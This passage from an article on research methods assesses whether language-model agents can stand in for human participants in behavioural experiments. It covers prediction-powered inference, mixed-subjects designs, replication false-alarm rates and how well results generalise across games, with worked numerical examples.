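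No finding reached the third tier. Bin Tareaf did not place convention formation there because agents agreed 2 to 28 times faster than the classical naming game, so their mechanism probably differs from the human one. But the classical game is a simulation. Centola and Baronchelli's groups of 24 people needed roughly 250 pairings to agree, about as many as Gemma-2 needed with shuffled names and two to three times as many as most of the other models. The two studies defined agreement differently, but the agents' speed looks much closer to people's than to the simulation's.

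The results on committed minorities are a better reason to doubt that agents match people. Bin Tareaf could estimate tipping points for seven models, and none of these were within the human range of 21% to 25%. Two were at 20% and five were at 30% or more.

The scale also needs caution. Bin Tareaf publicly deposited an analysis plan about three hours before the first run. It fixed the margins for the equivalence tests but did not include the tiers. The results could therefore have influenced the thresholds, which matters because convention formation only just met them. The article is also inconsistent, since its abstract says that current agent societies support only exploratory claims, while the main text grades convention formation as robust.

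Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues want agents to match people in their individual differences and decision rules as well as on average. Yet even a finding that met all these standards would concern an experiment that people have already taken part in.

### Using agents alongside people

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a statistical method for combining a small set of real measurements with a large set of predictions from any model. Researchers who use it do not have to assume that agents are like people.

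Suppose a researcher wants to know how often people in some population cooperate in a one-shot game. The researcher has background descriptions of 10,200 people and recruits 200 of them at random to play. An agent also plays as each of the 10,200. For any person,

human choice = agent's choice + (human choice − agent's choice)

The same is true of averages. The researcher can estimate the average agent choice cheaply from the 10,000 people who did not play, and the average gap from the 200 who did:

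estimate = agent average for the 10,000 + average of (human − agent) for the 200

If the agents cooperate 70% of the time when simulating the 10,000 people, that rate can be corrected using the 200 people who also played. Those people cooperated 40% of the time and their agents 68%, so the estimated cooperation rate for the population is 0.70 + (0.40 − 0.68) = 0.42. This is slightly above 0.40 because the agents cooperated a little less often for the 200 than for everyone else, which suggests that the people who played were slightly less cooperative than the population.

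The standard error of this estimate is

√(variance of (human − agent) ÷ 200 + variance of agent choices ÷ 10,000)

The second term is tiny, so precision depends almost entirely on how much the gap varies from person to person. A constant error does not reduce precision. If agents in a public goods game always gave exactly 5 points more than the person they represented, the researcher could subtract 5 and get nearly the precision of 10,000 human players.

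With yes-or-no choices, agents as far off as these help very little:

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.40 | ±0.068 |
| Combined, if agents cooperate for everyone who really did | 0.42 | ±0.063 |
| Combined, if agents' choices are unrelated to people's | 0.42 | ±0.094 |
| Agents only, counted as if they were people | 0.70 | ±0.009 |

The last row shows the danger of treating agents as participants, because the result is extremely precise but wrong. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirms that this naive use of predictions gives invalid results, while the method of Angelopoulos and colleagues controls its error rates. Poor predictions can reduce efficiency in the basic version of that method, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) states that they merely fail to improve it. The interval in the third row, for example,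 is valid but wider than the one from people alone.

Researchers can largely avoid this loss by multiplying the agents' choices by a weight, which is close to zero when the agents are uninformative. With the best weight and unlimited agents, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between agents' choices and people's. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with the people they represented, so 200 people would give about the precision of 208. With a correlation of 0.5, they would give the precision of about 267, and with 0.8, about 556. Researchers have to estimate the weight from the shared cases, so a small sample and a weak correlation can still cancel the gain.

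Studies that pool people and agents in this way are called mixed-subjects designs. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend statistical correction for confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance. They warn that the gains may be modest because human behaviour varies so much.

The method also has conditions that are easy to break:

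- The people who play must be a random sample of the population that the agents represent. Two hundred students cannot correct the agents' errors about pensioners.
- The predictions must not depend on the human answers used to correct them. If a researcher tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best fits the 200 people, the gap will look smaller than it is. The same can happen if the model has read those people's answers during training.
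- The cases must be independent. Players in a public goods group influence one another, so 200 people in groups of four provide 50 cases. In the naming game, a whole group is one case.

In a randomised experiment, predictions can also correct for chance differences between the groups. Suppose 55% of the people who read a message about fairness cooperate, compared with 45% of those who did not. A model given only their backgrounds had predicted 52% and 49%. Three points of the ten-point difference therefore probably come from chance, and the adjusted effect is seven points. Random assignment makes the predicted difference zero on average, so subtracting it does not bias the result, even if the model is poor. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) develops an adjustment of this kind, and its case studies suggest that language models can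 make informative predictions. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) proposes CALM, another framework for using such predictions.

### Replications and forecasts

Replicating many human experiments with agents can show how often the agents' results match people's. The largest such replication is by Cui and others. In the version that Hullman and colleagues describe, it covered 156 randomly selected experiments, and the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects.

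False alarms were as common as successes. Depending on the model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people were significant in the simulations. If a model with an 81% success rate and an 83% false-alarm rate were tested on 100 hypotheses that hold for people and 100 that don't, it would produce about 81 significant effects in the first set and 83 in the second, so a researcher couldn't use a significant result to tell which set a hypothesis came from. Some of the human experiments may have been too small to detect real effects, which would inflate the false-alarm rate. Still, a success rate means little unless researchers also report how often the model shows an effect when people don't.

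The result of a published experiment may also be in the model's training data. Researchers can rule this out by forecasting unpublished experiments and depositing the predictions before anyone collects the human data. *General Social Agents* did this for its new games. Training data on similar published experiments can still improve a model's forecasts, which is useful if the researcher only wants accurate predictions but is a problem if the researcher wants to claim that the agents' interactions produced the result.

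### Does a match carry over to a new setting?

Researchers want agents most where human data are missing, so they need to know whether success in one setting predicts success in another. Hullman and colleagues describe a range of optimistic answers. Some researchers extend a result only to close variants, such as the same game with more rounds. Xie and others argued that researchers can use agents to study trust more broadly because agents reproduce human behaviour in trust games. Kozlowski and Evans suggest that a match in one context could justify using agents to study subjects on which human evidence is difficult or impossible to obtain, such as past attitudes or new versions of the Stanford prison experiment, in which volunteers played guards and prisoners.

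Hullman and colleagues reply that no number of such matches can rule out systematic errors in the new setting. They accept the approach for exploratory work but not for confirmatory research. Defenders could answer that human experiments have a similar weakness, since economists routinely generalise from students to everyone else. The comparison is limited because researchers can repeat a student experiment with other people, and often have.

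The evidence supports using agents to predict human choices in close variants of a game more than it supports broad claims about people. In *General Social Agents*, a mixture of agents fitted to one game predicted human choices in related games. SILICA shows that a match in one game may not carry over to a game that differs more. Of Bin Tareaf's twelve models, Qwen3-32B came closest to the human distribution of choices in the 11–20 game, but its first-round contributions in the public goods game were far below people's.

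Researchers can measure how well agents' behavior predicts people's by comparing the two in several related games. Suppose that agents cooperate 28 percentage points more than people on average across ten games, and that they cooperate 70% of the time in an eleventh. The best prediction for people in the eleventh game is 42%. If the gap has a standard deviation of 5 points across the ten games, the 95% margin for this prediction is about 12 points. If the standard deviation is 25 points, the margin is 59 points and the prediction is useless. This calculation assumes that the new game is typical of the same family, which is reasonable for another version of the 11–20 game. The assumption is much harder to defend for the attitudes of people long dead, or for an experiment too harmful to run, where nobody can collect the human data that would reveal a mistake.
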